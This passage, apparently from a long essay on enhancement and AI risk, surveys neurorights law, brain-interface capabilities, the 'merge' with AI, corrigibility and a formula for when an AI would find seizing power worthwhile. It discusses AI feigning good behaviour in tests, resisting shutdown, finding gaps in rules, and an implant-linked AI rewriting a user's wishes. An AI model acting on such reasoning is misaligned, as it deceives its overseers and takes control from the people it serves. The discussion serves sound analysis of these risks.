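Enhanced people could also become dangerous while they still cared about art and friendship, if they and ordinary people no longer recognised each other as equals. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has made one of the most developed cases against radical enhancement. As Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to what humans can already achieve, but rejects enhancement that would take people far beyond Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived.

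Agar holds that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for another. Radical enhancement could serve some human values, such as longer life, at the expense of others. It would also be what he calls a transformative change, which alters how a person should evaluate her own experiences. A woman whose implant left her indifferent to her old friends might be glad of it afterwards, but this would not show that she had chosen well by her earlier values.

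Blackford replies that people make such choices all the time. They become parents, soldiers or doctors knowing that their priorities will change, and most people's values already include some openness to new ones. He also doubts Agar's suggestion that radically enhanced people would stop having children with ordinary people and so become a separate species, because the barriers would be mainly psychological and perhaps no greater than those between social classes. But he accepts that people considering radical enhancement can't yet observe anyone who has been through it, the way someone who wants to become a doctor can watch doctors at work. He therefore recommends a series of moderate steps, with time to assess the results after each.

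Agar's case is mostly about what enhanced people would lose. Blackford adds that enhancement could also endanger everyone else. People now feel a good deal of spontaneous empathy for one another. If humans and posthumans did not, cooperation between them might break down into hostility and civil strife.

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers and bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and might enslave or slaughter them. They thought ordinary humans might see this coming and kill the posthumans first. They called for an international treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes because they believed such experiments could lead to genocide.

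The argument does not require a large difference in values. If each side thinks the other may strike first, both have a reason to attack, even if both would prefer peace. It does require two recognisable groups, each powerful enough to frighten the other. A technology that spread gradually and came in many degrees might never produce such groups. History supports part of the prediction, since people have often enslaved and killed those they considered inferior. But they did so without any large biological difference between them, so enhancement may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such violence.

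Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who is much more favourable to enhancement, rejects the idea that greater abilities would bring greater moral standing. On his view, anyone who can understand and respond to moral reasons is a person, and all persons have the same basic rights. A posthuman would have no stronger right to life than anyone else, just as a brilliant physicist has no stronger right to life than her neighbour. Enhanced people might believe otherwise, but laws and institutions already exist to resist this familiar mistake. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he also proposes policies to spread valuable enhancements beyond a small class.

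Agar disputes the first part of this reply. He argued in 2013 that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible, even if we cannot imagine what would give them that status. Such beings might be justified in sacrificing ordinary humans for their own benefit, much as many people think medical research justifies sacrificing animals. If he is right, even posthumans who reasoned perfectly about morality could be a danger to us.

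Buchanan seems right that being cleverer does not make someone more of a person. But his argument is about which rights ordinary people would have, and the fear is that stronger beings would ignore those rights. His proposal to spread enhancements addresses that fear more directly, because people with access to the same technology are less likely to become a helpless class. The proposal would do less for anyone who refused enhancement.

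### Values imposed by a state

In the scenarios so far, enhanced people act on their own values. Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, considers what would happen if somebody else controlled people's neural interfaces. He argues that the interfaces could make totalitarian government permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Dictators usually have to fear rebellion at home, plots among their own officials and conquest from abroad. Interfaces that read the brain could expose people who hide their opposition. Those that alter its activity could punish a forbidden thought as it occurred, make citizens love their leader or prevent them from feeling anger at the state. The police could put an implant in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead them to the others. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Earlier writers, including George Orwell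 and the economist Bryan Caplan, had thought a totalitarian regime would need to rule the whole world to be secure, because otherwise its subjects could see that foreigners lived better. Rafferty thinks this comparison would not tempt people whose loyalty the state could increase through an interface.

He expects the effect to spread even without conquest. Democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorship and dictatorships sometimes become democracies, but with such devices only the first change would still happen. Suppose that in each century 20% of free countries fall and 30% of dictatorships become free. In the long run the free share settles at

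0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 60%

If all countries start free, 20% of free countries become dictatorships each century, and dictatorships never fall, then about 11% of countries (0.8¹⁰) would still be free after ten centuries, and the share would keep shrinking. Even if 2% of dictatorships became free each century, the free share would still fall to about 9% before levelling off.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the argument depends on devices that do not exist. Rafferty points out that experimenters could already evoke fear, pain and other emotions in 1969 by stimulating the brain. But provoking fear is much cruder than making someone loyal to a particular party. He also cites the 86% of interface researchers who expected the technology to reach the market in the near future, but their forecast is weak evidence about whether it could control political opinions. Benson-Tilsen notes that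 current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and that implants offer fewer than 10,000 connections, whereas he thinks a major gain in problem-solving would probably need over a million. Controlling people might take fewer connections than improving their problem-solving, particularly if the state relied on pain.

Rafferty also says too little about who would operate the system. If the ruler controls every official's loyalty, whoever gains access to the controls can replace the ruler. The ruler will also eventually grow old or die, and rivals for the succession could fight over the same controls. Rafferty suggests that rebels might disable implants with electromagnetic pulses or cyberattacks. So "permanent" is probably too strong, though a regime that lasted for centuries would still be terrible.

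The dangerous value in this scenario is the ruler's love of power, which is an ordinary human motive. The subjects might come to hold very strange values, but only because the ruler installed them.

A state might also amplify its citizens' intelligence without caring what else changed. It would have reason to raise abilities useful in war and commerce, but little reason to raise independence of mind. Benson-Tilsen suggests that regimes that forced people to undergo amplification might also force them to do dangerous AI research. If other countries tried to stop amplification through international pressure, the states that went ahead anyway would tend to be ones that also ignored rules on AI.

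### What the law covers

Laws could reduce the dangers of a split society and of state control, and governments have begun to write them. Many of the new rules draw on the idea of neurorights. These rights, such as a right to mental privacy, protect the brain and mind from technological interference.

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that legislation protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a headset. The case shows that a court can enforce the principle against a company that sells a consumer device, but not that courts could enforce it against a government determined to ignore their rulings.

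In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. These laws give consumers more control over what businesses do with such data, but they are not aimed at police or intelligence agencies. They also concern reading from the brain much more than writing to it. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem of imposed values. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the uses Rafferty would fear most.

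UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers. The recommendation applies to far more countries than any of the laws above, but it is not a treaty. Member states are expected to consider it and report what they have done, but face no penalty if they do nothing.

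None of these rules settles whether an adult may choose radical enhancement or who should have access to it. They mostly cover devices, so they would not stop a split that began with genes. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention (1997) forbids interventions intended to change the genome of a person's descendants, which is part of what Annas, Andrews and Isasi wanted. But the convention binds only the countries that have ratified it, and the United States and China have not.

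Rafferty doubts that legal limits would last. Governments have often suspended inconvenient protections in a crisis, and he thinks they would do the same with protections for the brain. Export controls would also be difficult, because brain interfaces need no rare material like enriched uranium, and foreign engineers could copy a consumer product by taking it apart. He is somewhat more hopeful about stigma against non-medical implants, though he expects norms to weaken in emergencies too. Current laws may still help in countries with independent courts, since they make it harder to build a system of control in small steps, but they do much less for people already living under a dictatorship.

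## The case for merging with machines so that values stay human

Rafferty fears that neural interfaces could become tools of dictatorship, but some people who build and fund them see them as protection against AI. They argue that if the danger is a conflict between humans and machines, humans might avoid it by merging with the machines. The resulting beings would be partly human, so human values would still shape the future. Other writers hope to make people more intelligent without merging them with machines, and expect that smarter people would be better at making AI safe.

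### One side instead of two

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for merging with machines in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He assumed that AI more intelligent than humans will arrive unless we destroy ourselves first. He reasoned that two species that want the same thing will come into conflict if only one can have it, and that humans and AI would both want to be the dominant species. He concluded that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another's well-being. Otherwise, humans might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

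Altman's AI is dangerous because it has the same goals as we do, unlike Bostrom's pi-computing machine, which pursues a goal we don't care about. Merging is an odd remedy, since humans already belong to one species and have fought each other for dominance throughout history. Members of a merged species would avoid this conflict if they cared about everyone's well-being, but Altman does not explain how merging would make them care.

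Altman also used the word "merge" loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples rather weaken his case, because it is not obvious that the people in them are in charge. He wrote that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms' influence, and that they pursue whatever aims their creators set.

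Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has suggested how merging with AI might keep its values human. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which he said that, with a tight enough link, "the AI wouldn't be 'other'". It would be part of you, and would relate to your cortex as your cortex relates to your limbic system. The limbic system is a group of deeper brain structures that contribute much to emotion and motivation, while the cortex does most of the planning. Much of that planning serves desires that arise in the limbic system, so perhaps a more intelligent artificial layer would serve both.

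The brain's two natural layers, however, grow together in one body, and neither can survive alone. An AI model would get its motives from training before anyone connected it to a brain, and it could keep running after the person died. Even the cortex sometimes overrides the other layer, as when a person on a diet resists hunger.

The policy writer Dean Ball defends a gentler version of this case in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He compares the merge to writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible by letting people look at their own thoughts. Writing changed human minds deeply, yet nobody now regards literate people as a rival species. Ball expects the merge to happen through countless personal decisions, perhaps involving nothing more invasive than earphones that read brain signals, and he doubts that people can keep up with AI otherwise. But unlike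 writing, which stays the same until somebody changes it, an AI agent connected to a brain would make its own choices.

### More intelligent humans as a safeguard

Benson-Tilsen's case for amplifying human intelligence does not depend on merging with machines. He begins with a reversal test. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. More intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk. He admits that this is not a proof. The first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might never have managed to build advanced AI.

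His better argument is that safety depends more on new ideas than destruction does. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that kills everyone may take much less understanding than building one that helps them. Developers who only want a powerful AI can also learn from repeated failures, while people who want a safe one may get a single attempt, because the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it. Extra intelligence is most useful where trial and error is impossible, so it should help safety more than it helps reckless development.

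He adds that more intelligent AI developers would find it harder to ignore the danger to themselves, especially if most of the people clearly smarter than them kept warning them about it. A society with millions of geniuses curing diseases would also have less reason to gamble on AI for cures.

An obvious objection is that many amplified people would work on more powerful AI, as many clever people do now. Benson-Tilsen replies that a society that directs its talent this way has a serious fault, and that correcting it will take more brainpower. But if the fault persists while intelligence rises, the new talent will speed up dangerous research first, so he would need to show that amplified people would correct the fault in time.

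Time is a problem for the whole plan. Yudkowsky, whose judgement Benson-Tilsen trusts on this question, recommends amplification on the assumption that the world has already delayed advanced AI. Genetically enhanced children would take about two decades to grow up. Amplification also has to be widely available, because a small amplified minority could escape everyone else's control. The argument therefore supports amplification mainly as something to do during a long pause in AI development.

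### What the devices can do in late 2026

Musk's version of the merge needs a far better link between brain and machine than anyone has built. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024, eight years after an accident paralysed him from the neck down. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

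Neuralink had 21 participants in its brain implant trials in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that normally precedes an application for approval. Its participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In January, the company claimed that its device had caused no serious adverse events (Santhosh, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*, 2026).

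With Neuralink's Telepathy implant, a participant attempts or imagines a movement, and software infers a command such as "move the cursor" or "click". Despite its name, the implant does not read thoughts in the everyday sense. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, cautions that most of the available evidence comes from trial registrations and company posts, not peer-reviewed reports.

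These implants also do not send signals into the brain. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active trials, one on controlling computers and robotic arms and one on turning brain activity into words. A vision implant, which would have to send such signals, is still "upcoming", although the company has tried one in a blind cat. Other firms' implants already stimulate the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but they adjust its activity without transmitting ideas.

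Neuralink has more ambitious plans. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a layer of neurons, grown outside the body, that would extend connections into the cortex. A device would read the layer with a camera or electrodes and write to it with light. The patent, issued on 17 November, does not show that this works in a person.

Engineers measure the speed of such links in bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own posts, gives 8 to 10 bits per second for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes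 another group's implant, which let one paralysed participant type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong.

Brain implants have made real progress. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best result in a Stanford University study in 2017 was 3.7 bits per second, four times the previous record. It also quotes Musk's 2024 forecast that implants would beat the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". So far, implants roughly match a computer mouse, so they greatly help people who cannot use one but offer little to everyone else.

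Figures from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a peer-reviewed test of a device that needs no surgery, reports 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for the device and only about 5 to 6 for an ordinary mouse. In *Think Fast*, the implant maker Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second. That benchmark measures how much information the hardware can convey, not how fast a person can decide what to say.

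Some newer companies want to avoid brain surgery. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI would back Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. The start-up raised $252 million in its first funding round. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that it hopes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and exchange signals with them by ultrasound. Merge Labs says its work will take "decades rather than years". That timeline is sensible for a research company, but powerful AI might well come first, which is a problem for anyone counting on a merge to protect them from it.

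Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that wants to turn thoughts into text with a headband. Conduit records people's brain activity during tasks such as writing and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning. Bashkansky reports that each tenfold increase in the hours of data improves the match by the same amount. She compares the present stage to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and describes the hardware only vaguely.

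A third company, Aleph, uses ultrasound to map the blood vessels of a living brain through the skull. Because active neurons receive more blood, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents the method as a step towards reading activity across the whole brain. It notes that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. But the company has published an image of blood vessels, which is still far from reading thoughts.

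### What a faster link would carry

All these companies want to widen the channel between brain and machine. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give reason to doubt that the channel is what holds people back. They gathered measurements of how much information people convey when they act, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. A word has about 5 characters, and each character carries only about 1 bit, because the next letter in English is often easy to guess. The typist's rate is therefore

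2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The rates for other activities are roughly similar. People process about 5 bits per second when memorising strings of zeros and ones, 10 when playing the computer game StarCraft professionally, and up to 39 when speaking. Ten bits per second is therefore only a rough guide. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits per second.

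Slow movement does not explain the gap. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. One world record took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of study. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. If an implant had made the movements instantaneous, the attempt would still have taken 5.5 seconds. Being 2.3 times as fast would transform the sport but would not make anyone superhuman.

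Today's implants still have room to improve. By Zheng and Meister's method, typing 40 words a minute conveys only about 3.3 bits per second. Beyond that, the gains may be small. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer through a brain link no faster than by telephone. Paradromics has a commercial reason to disagree but accepts the logic, saying that if human behaviour stays below 100 bits per second, a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wanted to do.

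Bostrom made a similar case about information going into the brain in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eyes already deliver millions of bits per second to a visual cortex that is very good at finding meaning in them, so a person who wants information from a computer can simply look at a screen. He thought the slow part was understanding it. Each brain also develops its own way of representing ideas, so nobody can copy a thought into it like a file. Serruya (2015), in *As we may think and be*, was more hopeful about interfaces but also expected the brain's limited attention to constrain them. Bostrom's worries about infection and bleeding look less serious after Neuralink's first 21 participants, if the company's account is right, but his doubt about what a healthy person would gain looks just as strong.

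The best reply is that Zheng and Meister measured people acting through ordinary bodies, and plans and meanings might form in the brain much faster than anyone can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that the speed of any such hidden activity is an open question, but argues that reading it would not amount to communication. A word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and a person may prepare a remark and then decide not to make it. Such activity counts as something the person has said only if they recognise and approve it. More electrodes would therefore produce more material to approve, and communication could go no faster than the person could approve it.

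Speed may not matter much for conveying values. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. If an AI already held a million detailed descriptions of what a person might care about, the person could in principle pick the right one in two seconds at 10 bits per second. But people cannot reliably recognise their own values in a description. An implant could record both a smoker's craving for a cigarette and the wish to be free of it, but someone would still have to decide which one counts. A faster connection would improve instructions and might give the AI better evidence about a person's values, but it would not give the AI a motive to act on them, even if the AI knew exactly what they were.

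### Which part decides

Suppose the artificial part of a merged mind writes 1,000 words a second. By Zheng and Meister's measure, that is 5,000 bits per second, and the human part could specify about 10 of those, or 0.2%. Checking the output would be easier than dictating it, but people read at only 28 to 45 bits per second, so the human part could review less than 1%. It would have to give general directions and leave everything else to the artificial part, as the owner of a large firm does with a manager.

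Owners often get roughly what they want from managers because they choose fairly honest ones and can dismiss those who are not. An AI with alien values would be like a dishonest manager with access to the owner's brain. Merging would therefore be safe only if developers had already made the AI trustworthy, which is the problem merging was meant to avoid.

A defender could answer that the link itself would help make the AI trustworthy, because the AI could continuously learn what the user wanted. Ball suggests that a system with enough brain data might express a user's desires better than the user can. OpenAI likewise expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent". Such an AI might well be more helpful, but it would also have much influence over what counts as the user's intention.

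Bashkansky's own picture of 2027 illustrates this. She imagines making coffee while a headband reads her brain and a model turns her vague thoughts into instructions, which it sends without asking her. When she briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate, an AI agent decides to update a chart she might want to show. She is delighted in the story, but she never asked for the chart, and someone who accepted hundreds of such guesses a day might lose track of which wishes had been their own.

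Devices that write to the brain would create another danger. If the person and the AI disagreed, the AI could end the disagreement by changing what the person wanted. They would then share values, as Musk hopes, but those values might be the machine's.

The human part of a merged mind would also be slow, so the competition that Bostrom described would favour merged minds that rarely relied on it and AI systems with no human part. Merging could therefore preserve human values in the people who joined and still leave those people with little influence.

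### Whether anyone human would be left

Some critics, including the philosopher Susan Schneider in *Artificial You* (2019), object that people who merge with AI might end their own lives without realising it. One reason is that nobody knows whether microchips can support conscious experience. If they cannot, a person who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would stop having experiences, even if the resulting system kept talking as before. Schneider proposes a test in which a chip temporarily takes over from one such part and the subject reports whether any of their experience is missing.

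Her other reason would apply even if chips could be conscious. Enthusiasts often hold that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive a move from brain to computer. But a scan might leave the original brain unharmed, and then two beings would have the same pattern. They cannot both be the original person, so having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. Radical enhancement also changes the pattern, and its supporters need to explain how much change a person can survive.

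Schneider's argument is much stronger against replacing a brain than against adding to one. A headband leaves the brain in place, and Musk's artificial layer would sit on top of a living cortex. Whether a person survives is also a separate question from whether her values do. She might survive an implant but stop caring about the people and causes she loved, or she might be replaced by a different being that still loved them. Someone who only wanted to keep human values in charge could accept that replacement, though the person herself might reasonably refuse it.

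Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, makes a similar objection about the whole species. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres contrasts this with Altman's earlier remarks, including one from 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded into the cloud. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories at will, so the boundaries between individuals would start to break down. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans". On this view, a merge would replace humanity as surely as a hostile AI would, although some humans would have consented to it.

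*The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, extends the point about boundaries to a scenario in which people merge with one another until few separate individuals remain. Its examples come mainly from science fiction, but they show that "one team" could also describe this outcome, which Altman presumably did not intend.

A defender can reply that Torres has picked the most extreme form of merging. People who use headbands or implants keep their bodies and their separate lives, and Arbaugh is no less human for moving a cursor with his mind. The defender could also say that human values deserve protection, rather than human biology, though whether replacement by a new species would be a loss is a separate dispute. The first reply is sound, but a milder merge also does less to put humans and AI on the same side, and a person wearing a headband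 would still face an AI with its own motives.

Torres also predicts that only the rich would be allowed to merge, keeping the digital afterlife for themselves. That prediction is far from certain, because the first recipients of Neuralink's implants have been paralysed volunteers in medical trials, and many technologies that began as luxuries became cheap. Ball hopes that merging will be a free personal choice, but worries most that people who would rather not merge may find it impossible to stay out.

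Torres's question about who would own the computers is harder to answer. An uploaded mind could exist only as long as somebody kept its hardware running, and whoever controlled that hardware could presumably edit or delete the mind. A person with an implant at least has a brain that works without a company's servers.

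## The case that beings with different values can live together safely

Merging is meant to remove the difference in values between humans and machines, while other writers would keep the difference and try to make it harmless. People already live fairly safely among neighbours, companies and foreign states that want different things, and perhaps they could also live safely with AI systems whose values are much stranger. Some of these writers want AI that refuses to do certain things whatever its other goals. Others put more trust in laws and trade that would make peace better for an AI than conflict.

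### Obedience instead of perfect values

Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well have alien motives but denies that this dooms us. He builds on Yudkowsky's distinction between sovereign and corrigible AI. A sovereign AI would have values so good that people could let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI would have imperfect values but would follow instructions and accept correction, including shutdown and changes to its values.

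He wants developers to aim for corrigibility. A sovereign AI would need almost exactly the right values if value fragility is true, which he accepts for the sake of argument. It would also take over the world. The results might be good, but humans would lose control, and he does not think even a perfectly benevolent dictator is clearly ideal.

A sovereign AI compares possible futures and steers towards the best one, whereas the motives that make an AI corrigible apply to its own actions. Similarly, a woman who refuses to lie may refuse today even though she foresees that this will lead her to tell five lies next year, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells in her lifetime. Carlsmith's ideal AI would check whether each action follows its instructions, so it would obey an order to shut down even though it could follow no instructions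 afterwards.

Such an AI could still work towards distant goals. If its owner told it to make money over ten years without breaking the law, it would have to plan years ahead. But it would care about making money only as part of following its instructions.

Developers can also restrict what an AI can do. They might increase its abilities only in settings it cannot escape, and test it at its new level before giving it riskier work. On this view, an AI needs to be corrigible only in the situations it will actually face, with the abilities it has.

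### Why strange motives might be good enough

Carlsmith compares corrigible AI with programs that label photographs. These programs make mistakes that no person would. For example, someone can alter a picture of a cat so that the program mislabels it but a person would not. The program evidently does not recognise cats as we do, yet it labels most new photographs well enough to be useful. An AI with alien motives might similarly behave well enough to be safe.

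He imagines two AIs that never lied in training. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would stop the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty might stop the second one too, because the two concepts could easily agree about that case. Two people might likewise disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act counts as a lie, and both might still be trustworthy.

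Small differences between a corrigible AI's concept of honesty and ours matter less here because the AI would use its concept as a filter, rejecting dishonest options and choosing among the rest on other grounds. Filtering requires a less accurate concept than searching for the most honest option. Similarly, a program needs a fairly good idea of a cat to recognise one in an unusual photograph, but a much better idea to produce the most catlike image possible, because a search for the highest score will exploit any flaw in how the program scores images. Even if the AI did look for the most honest action according to its own slightly different concept, the result would probably be odd rather than catastrophic. Power is useful for bringing about outcomes in the world, but an agent rarely needs it to make its next action honest.

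Carlsmith therefore thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have left a gap in their argument. They give reasons to expect an AI's motives to produce strange behaviour in some situations, but they need to show that those motives will lead to a catastrophic grab for power in the situations that matter. He knows of no good argument that corrigibility is this fragile, and anyone making one would have to explain why present systems behave as well as they do in unfamiliar situations.

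This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every imperfection is fatal, but it offers less reassurance. A program that mislabels one photograph in a thousand is useful, but AI agents that failed at the same rate over a million opportunities to do something disastrous would cause a thousand disasters. Carlsmith agrees that the standard for AI must be radically higher, and suggests that developers could use the many well-behaved copies of a model to deal with the few that go wrong. But copies of one model share its flaws, so they may go wrong together, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

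### How corrigibility could fail

Carlsmith has serious doubts of his own. An AI with a long-term aim has a reason to look for gaps in any rule that stands in its way. An AI taught not to lie might still take power by misleading officials with true statements. A longer list of forbidden acts may not help much, because an AI with thousands of routes to power needs only one that the list misses. Even an AI with human scruples might find a route that violates none of them.

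A rule also needs the right weight. If it has too little, the AI will break it for a large enough gain. With too much, the AI may refuse any task that carries the slightest risk of breaking the rule, which would make it useless. The rule might even stop applying, because an AI that learned what counts as a lie under one picture of the world might later adopt another in which the concept no longer has a clear meaning.

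The comparison with image programs breaks down if an AI feigns good behaviour. It might behave well in tests so that developers release it, and then act on its real aims once it has the chance. A program that labels cats has no such plan. Carlsmith is very worried about this possibility and thinks that alien motives are one likely source of it. Even without any pretence, an AI becomes harder to predict the stranger its motives are. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI smarter than humans. His hope is that AIs of intermediate ability will be obedient enough to help researchers find a better method first. (He was about to join Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, when he wrote the essay, though he spoke only for himself.)

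Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is a better target for now than a sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. Given instrumental convergence, a corrigible AI would have to be very good at reaching goals yet reliably pass up power, one of the best ways of reaching them. They also expect a superintelligence to constantly meet situations unlike those in its training, because it has more options. Carlsmith answers that developers may be able to avoid this mismatch by training the AI at the same level of ability at which they use it.

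Yudkowsky has also argued that capable agents will tend to act as if maximising a single consistent score, because inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. If it starts with juice, it will pay for coffee, then tea, then juice again, ending up with the same drink and three dollars less. If capable agents maximise a score over time, most will have the reason to resist shutdown that Bostrom described.

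Carlsmith doubts that this reasoning rules out corrigibility. The woman who refuses to lie can rank her options consistently at every moment, with her concern each day being not to lie that day. Her changing concerns may put her at a disadvantage, but it could be a small one. He points out that charm and energy do far more for a person's success than perfectly consistent preferences. This seems right, but the plainer problem remains that an AI told to make money will make more if it breaks the rules.

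One reader of Carlsmith's essay thinks this conflict is the flaw in his whole approach. An AI that is working hard to finish a task may treat an order to stop as one more obstacle. The reader also suspects that training teaches rules only shallowly. People keep to moral norms partly because they like to think of themselves as decent, but an AI might learn only that it should not think disobedient thoughts. The reader would rather give the AI one main goal, keeping the people it works for in control. Accepting correction would then serve that goal, and an AI with a slightly wrong version of it might want its developers to correct the error. This would be an improvement if it worked, but the reader concedes that developers would have to instil the goal by the same unreliable methods.

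Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Carlsmith wants researchers to train AIs in one range of situations and measure how they behave in others. This could show how quickly good behaviour breaks down as situations become less familiar. The results would be hard to interpret, though, if the AI knew it was being tested.

### When seizing power pays

An AI with weak scruples might still keep the peace if it had enough to lose. Let a successful seizure of power be worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt 0, and let cooperation be worth c. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

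p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

An attempt is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than c. An agent that gets 0.99 from cooperation needs a chance of success above 99%, while an agent that gets only 0.01 needs a chance above 1%.

The agent's goals largely determine which case it is in. Suppose that cooperating would permanently give it 1% of the world's resources and that successfully seizing power would give it everything. A machine that wants as much of the Earth's surface as possible to be smooth could smooth 1% of it by cooperating, so cooperation is worth 0.01 if smoothing the whole surface is worth 1. Because each extra hectare matters to it as much as the last, it would prefer a 2% chance of the whole planet to a guaranteed 1%.

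Now consider an AI that mostly wants to solve a long list of mathematical problems, for which 1% of the world's resources is plenty. It gives this aim 99% of the weight and smooth surfaces the other 1%. Cooperation is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9901

This AI would need a chance of success above 99.01% before trying to seize power was worthwhile. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more matter and energy. The mathematical AI has such a preference, but it would gain so little by seizing power that a 1% risk of losing everything would deter it. As Carlsmith objects, a reason to want power is not always a sufficient reason to try to take it.

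Agents therefore tend to favour peace if their goals can be satisfied with modest resources or have a near deadline. An AI that only wants to finish a report by Friday, for example, has no time to benefit from conquest. Goals that can always be furthered with more resources are dangerous, and so are goals about how everyone else behaves. An agent that wanted all human music to stop would need few resources, but it would gain almost nothing from peace.

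Failure may also be worse than 0, and the agent may dislike the things it would have to do on the way to power. Carlsmith includes both in his account of what keeps an AI from going rogue. If failure is worth −f and the agent's scruples cost it s, an attempt pays only when

p > (c + f + s)/(1 + f)

For the smoothing machine, c is 0.01. If it dreads failure as much as it wants success (f = 1) and has no scruples (s = 0), the chance of success it needs rises from 1% to about 50%.

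None of this helps much against an agent that is almost certain to win, unless it has scruples. With a 99.9% chance of success, even the mathematical AI would make the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of superiority in mind. But if the same AI had a scruple worth only 0.05, it would need a chance of success above 104%, so it would never attack. Carlsmith worries about gaps in the rules because the AI might find a route to power about which it has no scruple (s = 0).

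The agent's trust in humans matters too. If the mathematical AI thought that people would probably delete it once they learned its aims, it would gain very little by cooperating, however modest those aims were. Its owners could make it dangerous by threatening it, so they have a reason to make promises it can believe.

### Shared law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about the values of future machines and more about the law that humans and machines share. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for friends, demand for their skills, cheap goods, and protection against theft and violence, and would hardly choose by consulting a survey of each country's values. Similarly, he argues, people deciding which immigrants to admit should mostly want capable, law-abiding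 partners, whatever else those partners care about.

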